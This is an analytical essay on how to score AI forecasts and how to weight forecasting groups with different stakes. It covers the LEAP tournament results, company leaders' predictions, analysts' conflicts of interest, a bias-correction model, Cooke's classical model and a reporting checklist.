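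Members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, each beat the typical individual forecaster. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters. Comparing a group's median with one person's forecast is therefore unfair to the individual.

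The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-term warnings to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had hardly changed either side's views on the threats to humanity. Short-term accuracy hasn't settled the disagreement either, because its correlations with participants' estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

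A more direct test will come in 2030, when the institute resolves a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### LEAP's forecasts about mathematics

LEAP's FrontierMath question had three deadlines. The first has passed, and AI has already exceeded the median forecasts for the other two. Models reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The question is about the highest score achieved by each date, so the final figures can't be lower than 94%.

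| End of | Experts (median) | Public (median) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | at least 94% |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | at least 94% |

Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The public's were lower for every date, and therefore less accurate.

Forecasters also gave a range. For 2025, the experts' median 75th percentile was 41.3%, so the result fell just inside the middle half of a typical expert's range. For 2027, it was 70%, which AI exceeded by 24 points, more than a year early. The experts' range for 2025 was reasonable, but they expected much slower progress after that than actually occurred.

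The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published LEAP accuracy scores by group, but its scoring rule is easy to apply to the group medians for 2025. The experts' three median percentiles were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%. Suppose the rule charges a quarter of a point for each point by which a 25th percentile is too low, half a point for each point of error in the 50th, and a quarter of a point for each point by which a 75th percentile is too high. The experts' penalty is then

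0.25 × 17.4 + 0.5 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 9.4.

The public's percentiles were 20%, 27% and 35%. All three were too low, and a 75th percentile that is too low costs three-quarters of a point for each point of error, so the public's penalty is

0.25 × 20.7 + 0.5 × 13.7 + 0.75 × 5.7 = 16.3.

The difference is larger than the four-point gap between the medians suggests, mainly because the public's upper estimate was too low as well.

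LEAP's other mathematics question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2040. The other groups gave similar answers.

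AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November. All the groups had predicted far slower progress, and were wrong by about the same amount, so their answers to this question aren't evidence that any group knew more. Individual experts differed much more than the groups did. On a squared-error scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score, an expert who gave 50% for 2030 scores 0.25 and one who gave 10% scores 0.81.

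Those scores assume that the question resolves "yes", which requires the Clay Institute to report a solution. The institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize. If it makes no report before the end of 2027, the question for that date resolves "no", and a forecaster who gave 10% will earn an almost perfect 0.01 even though AI had solved two of the problems. Several panelists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 for this reason. Even if they were right about the rules, a good score wouldn't show that they were right about AI.

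Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Some panelists explicitly considered company leaders' stakes, and one with a low forecast dismissed "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". The spokespeople did have an interest, but ignoring them made the forecast on this question worse.

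### Todd's ranking

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panelist, compared forecasts from several sources with about 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group he found to have been mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. He thought that expecting whatever leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have worked well.

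His evidence goes beyond benchmarks. LEAP's forecasters mostly expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The largest errors were in mathematics. In a later ESPAI round, in December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054.

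The general direction of these errors is well supported, but the ranking is less certain. The tournament supports Todd's view that superforecasters were slower than experts, but the two groups were about equal on LEAP's two mathematics questions. Todd also drew on surveys with different respondents and different questions, and he chose the comparisons after seeing the results. He had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that sceptics were wrong, although he also reports his own failures, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

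Many of his examples are forecasts for the end of 2026 or later that AI had already surpassed by October. Checking forecasts before their dates makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. His own forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high, but that can't be confirmed until the year ends.

Even very optimistic forecasters were sometimes too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would be bringing in $38 billion a year in revenue by September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion. But according to Todd, events overall had moved only 70–90% as fast as the scenario projected.

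### What company leaders got right

Leaders of AI companies rarely give probabilities, so outsiders can usually check only whether the predicted event happened by the date given. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website by AI Forecast Ledger that tracks prominent claims, had resolved five of its 12 claims by August. Three of the five came from company leaders, and none of those three predictions came true by its deadline. The table adds claims that Murphy and colleagues collected.

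| Claim | Subject | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | Capability | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis: DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize Problem | Capability | About July 2026 | Another company did so in September |
| Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | Capability | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman: AGI | Capability | January 2029 | Not yet due |
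| Hassabis: AGI | Capability | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce | Adoption | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | Adoption | About September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10–20% | Jobs | May 2030 | Not yet due |
| Musk: AI and robots replace all jobs | Jobs | 2030 | Not yet due |

On a strict count, none of the four claims that have fallen due came true on time, but that count doesn't measure how late they were. Hassabis expected a solution within 18 months, and AI produced one about 20 months after he spoke. The median LEAP expert's answers imply that the odds of a solution would not reach 50% until the later 2030s, about a decade too late, and the ESPAI median was 28 years too late. On this question, Hassabis, an executive with an obvious stake, came much closer than the researchers.

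Hassabis had inside information, because Google DeepMind had had a team of about 20 people working on the Navier–Stokes problem for three years. But OpenAI solved it, so knowing about his own company's project can't fully explain why his date was nearly right.

Calling Amodei's claim about code "missed" also overstates its error. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, about a year after his deadline. That delay fits Todd's rule of six to 18 months, but the evidence comes only from the company that makes the tool. If Amodei meant all software, checking his claim would require evidence from far more employers.

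Vague forecasts are the hardest to score. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines "by 2027", which could mean by the start of that year or by the end of it.

Forecasts about jobs need to be scored separately from forecasts about what AI can do, because a forecaster can be right about AI's abilities and wrong about their effect on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would make radiologists obsolete within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (2026) quotes his explanation of why this didn't happen. He said that cheaper interpretation had led hospitals to perform more scans, and that he had misunderstood the profession because he based his idea of it on one former student who only read scans.

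Hanania makes the same distinction about the industry as a whole in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, arguing that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, while those who predicted a transformed world are still waiting for the growth and job losses. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, but most forecasters hadn't expected one by now. The period covered by Amodei's warning about unemployment doesn't end for more than three years. Company leaders have therefore earned some credit for their forecasts of capability, but not yet for their forecasts of jobs.

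### Financial analysts with a stake

Finance provides much stronger evidence that stakes can bias forecasts. Underwriters, the banks that help a company sell its first shares to the public, earn fees from the company and may want more of its business. Their analysts also advise investors on whether to buy the shares.

Roni Michaely and Kent Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999) compared lead underwriters' analysts with others who recommended newly listed shares in the early 1990s. Soon after listing, the underwriters' analysts issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than the others. The shares they recommended then performed worse than those recommended by analysts at unconnected firms. If the underwriters had used their access to the companies to pick better shares, their analysts' picks should have performed better.

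The same banks' recommendations did better when the banks weren't the underwriter, so differences in skill between banks don't explain the result. A company may choose the bank that already likes it most, so some of the optimism could be sincere. Either way, investors who followed the advice lost out, and Michaely and Womack found that share prices didn't fully allow for the bias.

Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), found a possible reason for individual analysts to be optimistic. They followed the earnings forecasts and careers of about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better career prospects. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering shares that their employer had underwritten,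 and across the profession during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

AI companies are now in a boom too, and their employees may face similar rewards. But analysts publish their recommendations under their own names, so the finance studies are a better guide to leaders' public claims than to Anthropic's staff poll. Those studies could also use comparisons between thousands of shares and the market as a whole, so a general boom didn't make every optimist look skilful. AI researchers lack such a comparison.

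### One fast period

Since 2022, AI capabilities have mostly improved faster than surveys predicted, so anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have scored well, even without better information. Scores can therefore hide real knowledge. In an invented example, three people forecast how many points AI will gain on each of five tests. An enthusiast predicts 30 points on every test and a sceptic predicts 10. An insider knows which tests AI will improve on most, but she is cautious and predicts 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

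| Forecaster | Average error if AI gains 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points | Average error if it gains 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 12 | 24 |
| Sceptic | 20 | 4 |
| Cautious insider | 15 | 9 |

The enthusiast's forecasts are the most accurate in the fast period and the sceptic's are in the slow one, although neither person can distinguish between the tests. To detect the insider's knowledge, an analyst can correct each person's forecasts for their average bias and then compare the remaining errors. In the fast period, these average 12 points each for the enthusiast and the sceptic, and 6 for the insider.

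Nobody seems to have scored company staff this way. Doing so would require their forecasts on a range of questions, including some where AI progressed slowly. If staff correctly predicted which benchmarks would stall, general enthusiasm about AI couldn't explain their accuracy.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 generally gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Epoch AI found that the two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate, with a slight and statistically insignificant advantage for the group with later dates. The sample as a whole was optimistic, so this doesn't show how accurate more sceptical respondents would have been.

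The number of resolved AI questions is also small. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that superforecasters originally earned their title over seasons of about nine months, each with more than 100 questions. Four related AI benchmarks from one tournament are too few to show that superforecasters are generally worse than AI experts, or that company leaders are better than both.

The record so far counts against dismissing company forecasts of capability as hype. Discounting them heavily because of the leaders' stakes would usually have made them less accurate. But the record doesn't show whether the leaders were well informed or just leaned in the direction that events happened to take.

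Past errors are also a poor basis for a fixed correction, because forecasters learn from them. Todd says he first assumed that AI's faster progress since 2024 might slow down again, and that his forecasts improved once he dropped the assumption. LEAP's superforecasters also raised their expectations between 2025 and 2026. An analyst who adjusted superforecasters' 2026 answers for their 2022 errors could be correcting a mistake the forecasters had already fixed.

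## Choosing weights for groups with different incentives

An analyst who knows how far two groups differ, and something about their past accuracy, still has to decide whether and how to combine their answers. Suppose 1,300 employees of AI companies and 100 academics forecast the score, from 0 to 100, that the best AI system will reach on a difficult test in 2030. The employees' answers average 70 and the academics' average 50. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is plausible, since Anthropic's staff poll drew 1,334 replies and most surveys of specialists have far fewer people in each category.

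### Six ways to report the same answers

Counting every answer once gives (1,300 × 70 + 100 × 50) / 1,400, or 68.6. ESPAI's organisers count their respondents this way, and so does Pew Research Center with its AI experts. The analyst then doesn't have to judge whose opinion is worth more, but the figure depends heavily on who replied. If only 100 employees had answered, with the same average answer, the figure would have been 60.

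Giving each group equal weight also produces 60, however many people reply from each. Murphy and colleagues chose this method for LEAP's four categories of expert, so a profession with many replies can't dominate the result. The analyst then has to judge how to draw the categories. If she splits the academics into computer scientists and economists, who both average 50, academia gets two-thirds of the weight and the result falls to 56.7.

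Performance weights favour people who did well on questions with known answers. Their best-known defender is the mathematician Roger Cooke, whose method has its own part below. Analysts without test results sometimes use credentials instead. In an analysis for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the writer multiplied superforecasters' weights by 20 and divided those of people with no forecasting experience by five, so one superforecaster counted as much as 100 novices. The writer called them ad hoc and admitted not knowing how to turn predictors of accuracy into proper weights.

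Discounting for stakes means giving less weight to anyone who gains from a particular answer. Counting each employee as half a respondent gives 67.3, which is close to 68.6.

Correcting for bias means changing the forecasts themselves. AI Impacts recommends trying this when groups disagree because of bias, and looking into what the better-informed group knows when they disagree because one group has more information. Todd's rule of adding six to 18 months to company leaders' promises is one such correction. If the analyst subtracts 10 points from every employee's answer and then weights all respondents equally, she gets 59.3.

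Finally, the analyst can report 70 and 50 separately, without combining them. Pew does this with experts and the public, and Murphy and colleagues keep experts, superforecasters and the public apart. Separate figures suit readers who want to know what each group thinks, and they preserve disagreement that may matter for a decision. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, which nobody should board just because the majority disagrees. But someone who has to set a budget or a deadline will often need one number, and if the analyst doesn't supply it, readers will weight the groups themselves.

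### Should insiders count for less, or for more?

The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* argues that people should read the documents accompanying a major model release as advertising aimed at customers and investors, because each release represents billions of dollars of spending and a chance to attract billions more. This is a good reason to be careful with launch announcements and chief executives' speeches. It applies much less to an anonymous staff poll, where a single employee has almost nothing to gain by exaggerating.

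80,000 Hours values company leaders' access despite their incentives, but says they have no special skill at forecasting and have been too optimistic in the past. It still gives some weight to their forecasts, as it does to those of every other group it reviews.

It is less clear how much employees can see. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, a post from a group that works on AI safety, points out that employees learn about their own company but have to wait like everyone else for news of its competitors. Companies also keep some information from their own employees. Secrets do leak, and the post's author often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another. The author was unsure how much employees' advantage is worth overall.

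If these limits are real, insiders deserve extra weight mainly on questions about what their own company's systems will be able to do within a year or so. Knowing about an unreleased model is much less helpful for forecasting unemployment in 2035, and insiders still have a stake in that question. It therefore makes little sense to give insiders a single weight for a whole survey.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because an employee can know more than an academic and still tend to forecast too high. An analyst who thinks so should adjust the employee's forecasts downward and keep their weight the same. Lowering the weight would leave the bias in the forecasts and lose some of the employee's knowledge.

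### A model of group bias

A simple model separates the size of a group's bias from how reliable the group is once the analyst has allowed for it:

group average = truth + group bias + sampling noise.

The group bias is the error that would remain if every member of the group had answered. Sampling noise is the extra error from hearing from only some of them, and its variance is the variance of individual answers divided by the number of respondents.

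The analyst doesn't know each group's bias, so she has to estimate it and state her uncertainty. Suppose she expects the employees to be 10 points too high, with a standard deviation of 15, which means she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that their bias is between −5 and +25. She expects no bias from the academics, with a standard deviation of 10. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 among employees and 25 among academics.

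She begins by subtracting the expected biases, which leaves 60 for the employees and 50 for the academics. Then she works out how far each corrected average could be from the truth:

employees: 15² + 20²/1,300 = 225.3

academics: 10² + 25²/100 = 106.25

If the employees' share of the weight is w, and the two groups' errors are independent, the variance of the combined forecast is w² × 225.3 + (1 − w)² × 106.25. This is smallest when w = 106.25 / (225.3 + 106.25), or 32%. Weighting each group by 1/(variance of the bias + sampling variance) gives the same answer for any number of groups. The combined forecast is

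0.32 × 60 + 0.68 × 50 = 53.2,

with a standard deviation of 8.5. Counting heads gave 68.6.

Much of that drop comes from assumptions that somebody could reasonably reject.

| Assumption | Employees' share of the weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' bias +10, uncertain by 15 | 32% | 53.2 |
| Employees' bias zero, uncertain by 15 | 32% | 56.4 |
| Employees' bias zero, uncertain by 5 | 81% | 66.2 |
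| Employees' bias +10, uncertain by 30 | 11% | 51.1 |
| Employees' bias zero, uncertain by 15, and academics' bias −10 | 32% | 63.2 |

Changing the employees' expected bias from +10 to zero raises the answer by 3.2 points, because each point of expected bias affects the answer only in proportion to the employees' share of the weight. Confidence in the bias estimate matters more. Someone who is fairly sure that employees have no bias gets 66.2, close to the result from the head count. The last row may be the most realistic for questions about AI capabilities, because researchers outside the companies have mostly predicted too little progress since 2022. Treating academics as the unbiased standard is also an assumption.

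We can't tell from the survey alone which row is right. After correction, the two averages differ by 10 points in the first row and by 20 in the second. Under the stated uncertainties, the difference has a standard deviation of about 18, so neither gap would be surprising. Evidence about bias has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from past questions.

Suppose employees' forecasts were 10 points too high on average across eight independent resolved questions, and their errors had a standard deviation of 15 points. The uncertainty in their bias on the next question is then √(15² + 15²/8), or about 15.9 points. The first term is the variation in bias between questions, and the second is the uncertainty in the average bias, which is estimated from only eight questions. If all eight questions were about the same year of fast AI progress, they wouldn't be independent, and the real uncertainty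 would be larger.

#### Lower weights leave a known bias in place

If the employees' forecasts are 10 points too high and the academics' are right on average, the pooled figure is too high by 10 points times the employees' share of the weight. If every respondent counts equally, that share is 93% and the error is 9.3 points. Giving each employee half the weight of an academic reduces the error only to 8.7 points, and giving each a tenth reduces it to 5.7. Only a weight of zero removes the error completely, but that discards everything the employees know. Subtracting 10 points from the employees' forecasts removes the bias at any weight.

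Giving a group less weight is a sensible response to *uncertainty* about its bias, and in the formula a larger standard deviation means a smaller weight. The formula doesn't include the principle that nobody should judge their own cause, but a public body that accepts the principle can leave the employees out of its own figure and print their answer beside it.

#### More respondents don't shrink a shared bias

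The uncertainty about the employees' corrected average is 15.0 points with 1,300 respondents and would be 16.0 with 13. More interviews help so little because they average out individual quirks but not the bias the employees share. Combining four groups with independent biases, each uncertain by 15 points, would reduce the uncertainty to about 7.5. A survey organiser with money left over should therefore recruit a different kind of respondent or fund research into the bias before inviting more of the same people.

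### How Cooke's classical model works

Cooke's method, the classical model, weights individuals regardless of where they work. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it as the best-known way of using experts' measured performance to combine their judgements, and as fairly demanding to carry out. Government agencies and researchers have used it on subjects including nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

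Before the main questions, the experts answer a set of test questions from their own field, often about ten. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, and if the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

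The calibration score measures how well the actual pattern fits. With N questions, the analyst computes

T = 2N × sum of s × ln(s/p),

where s is the share of true answers that landed in a bin and p is the share that should have. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by luck, according to a standard chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

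Two invented experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten questions. Ana's four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives her a T of 0.89 and a score of 0.83. Ben's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers are outside ranges that he was 90% sure would contain them. His T is 15.0 and his score is 0.0018.

The other half of the method is an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges. The analyst compares an expert's distribution with a flat one over an interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus a margin of 10% at each end. Doubling this score roughly corresponds to halving the width of a 90% range, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020).

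An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by informativeness. If Ben is twice as informative as Ana, he still gets only about 0.4% of the weight. Calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds or thousands and informativeness by much less, so people can't gain influence by giving narrow ranges that turn out wrong. The full method also gives zero weight to anyone below a calibration threshold, which the analyst chooses to make the combined forecast score best on the test questions.

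LEAP panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so an analyst could score them in the same way, using four bins with 25% probability each. The scoring would not use information about their employers.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke's weights, which are set using test questions, nearly always beat equal weights on those same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which they did so in 44 of 45 studies. It also raises the objection that the comparison judged the forecasts with the same formula used to set the weights.

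Weights should be judged by how well they perform on new questions. Experts usually judge things that nobody will observe for years, so researchers set aside some of the test questions, use the rest to set the weights, and score the result on the ones they set aside. Early attempts gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

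Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, argue that hiding one question at a time, as these researchers did, is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst hides one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast against the hidden tail. Hiding a head lowers the chance of heads in the same way, so the forecast is always scored on a result it has just been made to treat as less likely.

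They preferred to set the weights using 80% of the questions and test them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke and his co-authors later extended the count to 42 of 49.

These totals use the combined score, which covers both calibration and informativeness. On hidden questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weights still had the higher combined score because their forecasts were much more informative. Someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as they should might still prefer equal weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as performance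 weights or only slightly worse.

Cooke also has a stake, since he invented the method and co-wrote both favourable analyses. Both build on computer code by Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani, who had earlier found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. However, Mazzuchi also co-wrote the later of Cooke's two analyses. But Eggstaff's team also compared how close the medians were to the truth, which plays no part in Cooke's weights. The performance-weighted median was closer than the equally weighted one in 74% of predictions on hidden questions.

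Another test checks whether experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each of the 49 panels 1,000 times, which would make little difference if good scores were luck. In 20 panels, the real average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty. About three-quarters of the 530 experts did badly enough for a conventional statistical test to reject their probabilities.

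AI surveys can gain some accuracy without weights by changing how they combine forecasts. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' middle guesses was 533. The analysts got close to 200 by averaging the experts' whole probability distributions and taking the median of the result, whether or not they weighted the experts by performance.

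Across 570 predictions, averaging the middle guesses produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore cut the typical error by only about 12%, and this was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

Averaging the percentiles instead can produce a narrow range that every expert considers nearly impossible. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6. An analyst who combines forecasts from company staff and sceptical academics could easily make this mistake.

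### Good test questions are hard to find

In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator wrote test questions about past changes in food prices, the same kind of quantity the study was forecasting. Nobody can write such questions about the arrival of AGI, which has no past instances. The closest available questions are about benchmark scores, company revenue or AI use over the next year or two, and someone who answers those well may have no special insight into 2050. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

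LEAP may eventually provide better evidence. Murphy and colleagues ask about near and distant dates in the same surveys so they can compare respondents' accuracy on the near dates with their beliefs about the distant ones. The panel answers five or six questions a month, so it should accumulate plenty of data, although many of the questions won't resolve for years.

Elsewhere, having too few test questions is a problem. Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation*, consider ten questions too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. By their calculation, detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke's defenders can reply that real differences are often very large. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst one's. Ten questions are therefore enough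 to show that Ben is poorly calibrated, but not to rank two people who are both fairly good.

The weights can also depend heavily on the choice of test questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights of 20 experts using every possible set of 13 out of 16 test questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%.

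Another weakness of AI questions is that forecasts on them tend to be wrong together. If models improve faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue can all be too low for the same reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the standard calibration score then counts one surprise as many separate mistakes. In simulations, it rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

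More questions of the same kind help only up to a point. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding questions can never give more information than about 15 independent questions would. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven. A hundred questions about AI benchmarks from one period of rapid progress could therefore be a weaker test than a dozen questions about different subjects. The analyst can correct the score for this correlation, but has to estimate it from the same few questions.

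Company staff pose two more difficulties. First, the method requires test questions whose answers the experts don't know, and an employee may already have seen the score of a model that her company hasn't released. Second, a stake may affect only the answers to questions that matter to the respondent. Someone could answer the test questions honestly, receive a large weight, and then exaggerate on the one forecast that journalists will quote. Test questions can reveal overconfidence or general optimism, but not strategic reporting confined to the main question.

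For performance weighting, Cooke and colleagues discourage sending questionnaires to a long list of experts and hoping that enough reply. They prefer interviews or supervised meetings with a chosen panel. A survey like ESPAI, with thousands of respondents and no test questions, would need a different design before it could use performance weights.

### How weighting goes wrong

If the employees' forecasts average 70 and the other group's average 50, an analyst who wants an answer of 65 can get it by giving the employees three-quarters of the weight and justifying that choice afterwards. Analysts can prevent this by committing to the weights and bias assumptions in writing before the forecasts arrive. Performance weights offer some protection, because they are based on answers to test questions and not on the forecasts of interest. But the choice of test questions can change the weights a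 lot.

Performance weighting can also give most of the weight to very few people. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* describes a panel of nine who estimated the risk of death within 30 days. Two surgical residents together received 93% of the weight, and the combined estimate for every patient description was lower than with equal weights. The residents may well have been the best judges, but readers of an AI forecast would want to know if two employees of one company had received that much of the weight.

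Job titles are a poor measure of people's stakes in AI. LEAP's categories, for example, don't show who owns shares. Suppose that owning AI shares raises a person's forecast by 10 points, and that 80% of the employees and 30% of the academics own some. The average bias is then 8 points among employees and 3 among academics. Subtracting 10 points from the employees' forecasts and nothing from the academics' would make the employees' average 2 points too low and leave the academics' 3 points too high.

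Penalizing people for disclosing a stake also encourages them not to disclose it. Many AI researchers have both a university post and a company job, and once they learn that "industry" answers count for less, they can truthfully report only the university post. In the example, suppose 100 of the 1,300 employees do this and their answers also average 70. The average for academics, the group the analyst trusts, rises from 50 to 60. The employees' corrected average is still 60, so the combined forecast rises from 53.2 to 60, even though fewer than 8% of the employees changed the affiliation they reported. Respondents who know about the correction can also simply add 10 points to their answers before the analyst subtracts them.

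When asking respondents about their holdings, it is therefore better to promise that their individual forecasts won't count for less because of what they disclose. The analyst can still use the disclosures to estimate how forecasts vary with equity, and apply any correction to the group.

Weights also can't correct an error that every group makes in the same direction, because a weighted average of two forecasts always lies between them. For the FrontierMath score in 2030, LEAP's experts had a median forecast of 75% and the public 50%. AI had passed 90% by September 2026, so no weighting of those two groups could have produced the right answer. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in LEAP's fourth wave, when AI benchmark results outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

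In the model, a shared error adds the same amount to every group's average. It doesn't change the best weights, but it makes the combined forecast less certain. If the employees and academics shared an error with a standard deviation of 8 points, on top of their separate biases, the uncertainty in the combined forecast would rise from 8.5 points to 11.7. We can detect a shared error only by comparing forecasts with outcomes, because it doesn't make the groups disagree. Any correction based on that comparison should apply to all the groups.

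### A reporting checklist

A report that compares or combines groups should let readers undo the analyst's choices. It should show the range of opinion next to every headline figure. Adamczewski would also replace the single year by which respondents see a 50% chance with two dates, such as those for a 20% and an 80% chance.

- Give the number of people invited and the number who answered in each group, and explain how the analyst assigned people to groups.
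- Show each group's median and the range of its middle half before any pooled figure.
- State what the pooled figure is for: describing a population, predicting an outcome, or keeping interested parties out of a decision.
- List the weights, the expected bias of each group and the uncertainty about it, with the evidence for each number.
- Say when the analyst fixed these choices, and mark any that came after the answers.
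- Repeat the result with equal weight per group, with no bias correction, and with each group left out in turn.
- Report the largest share of the weight that any one person or employer holds.
- Describe what respondents disclosed about their holdings, who paid for the survey, and what the analysts themselves stand to gain.
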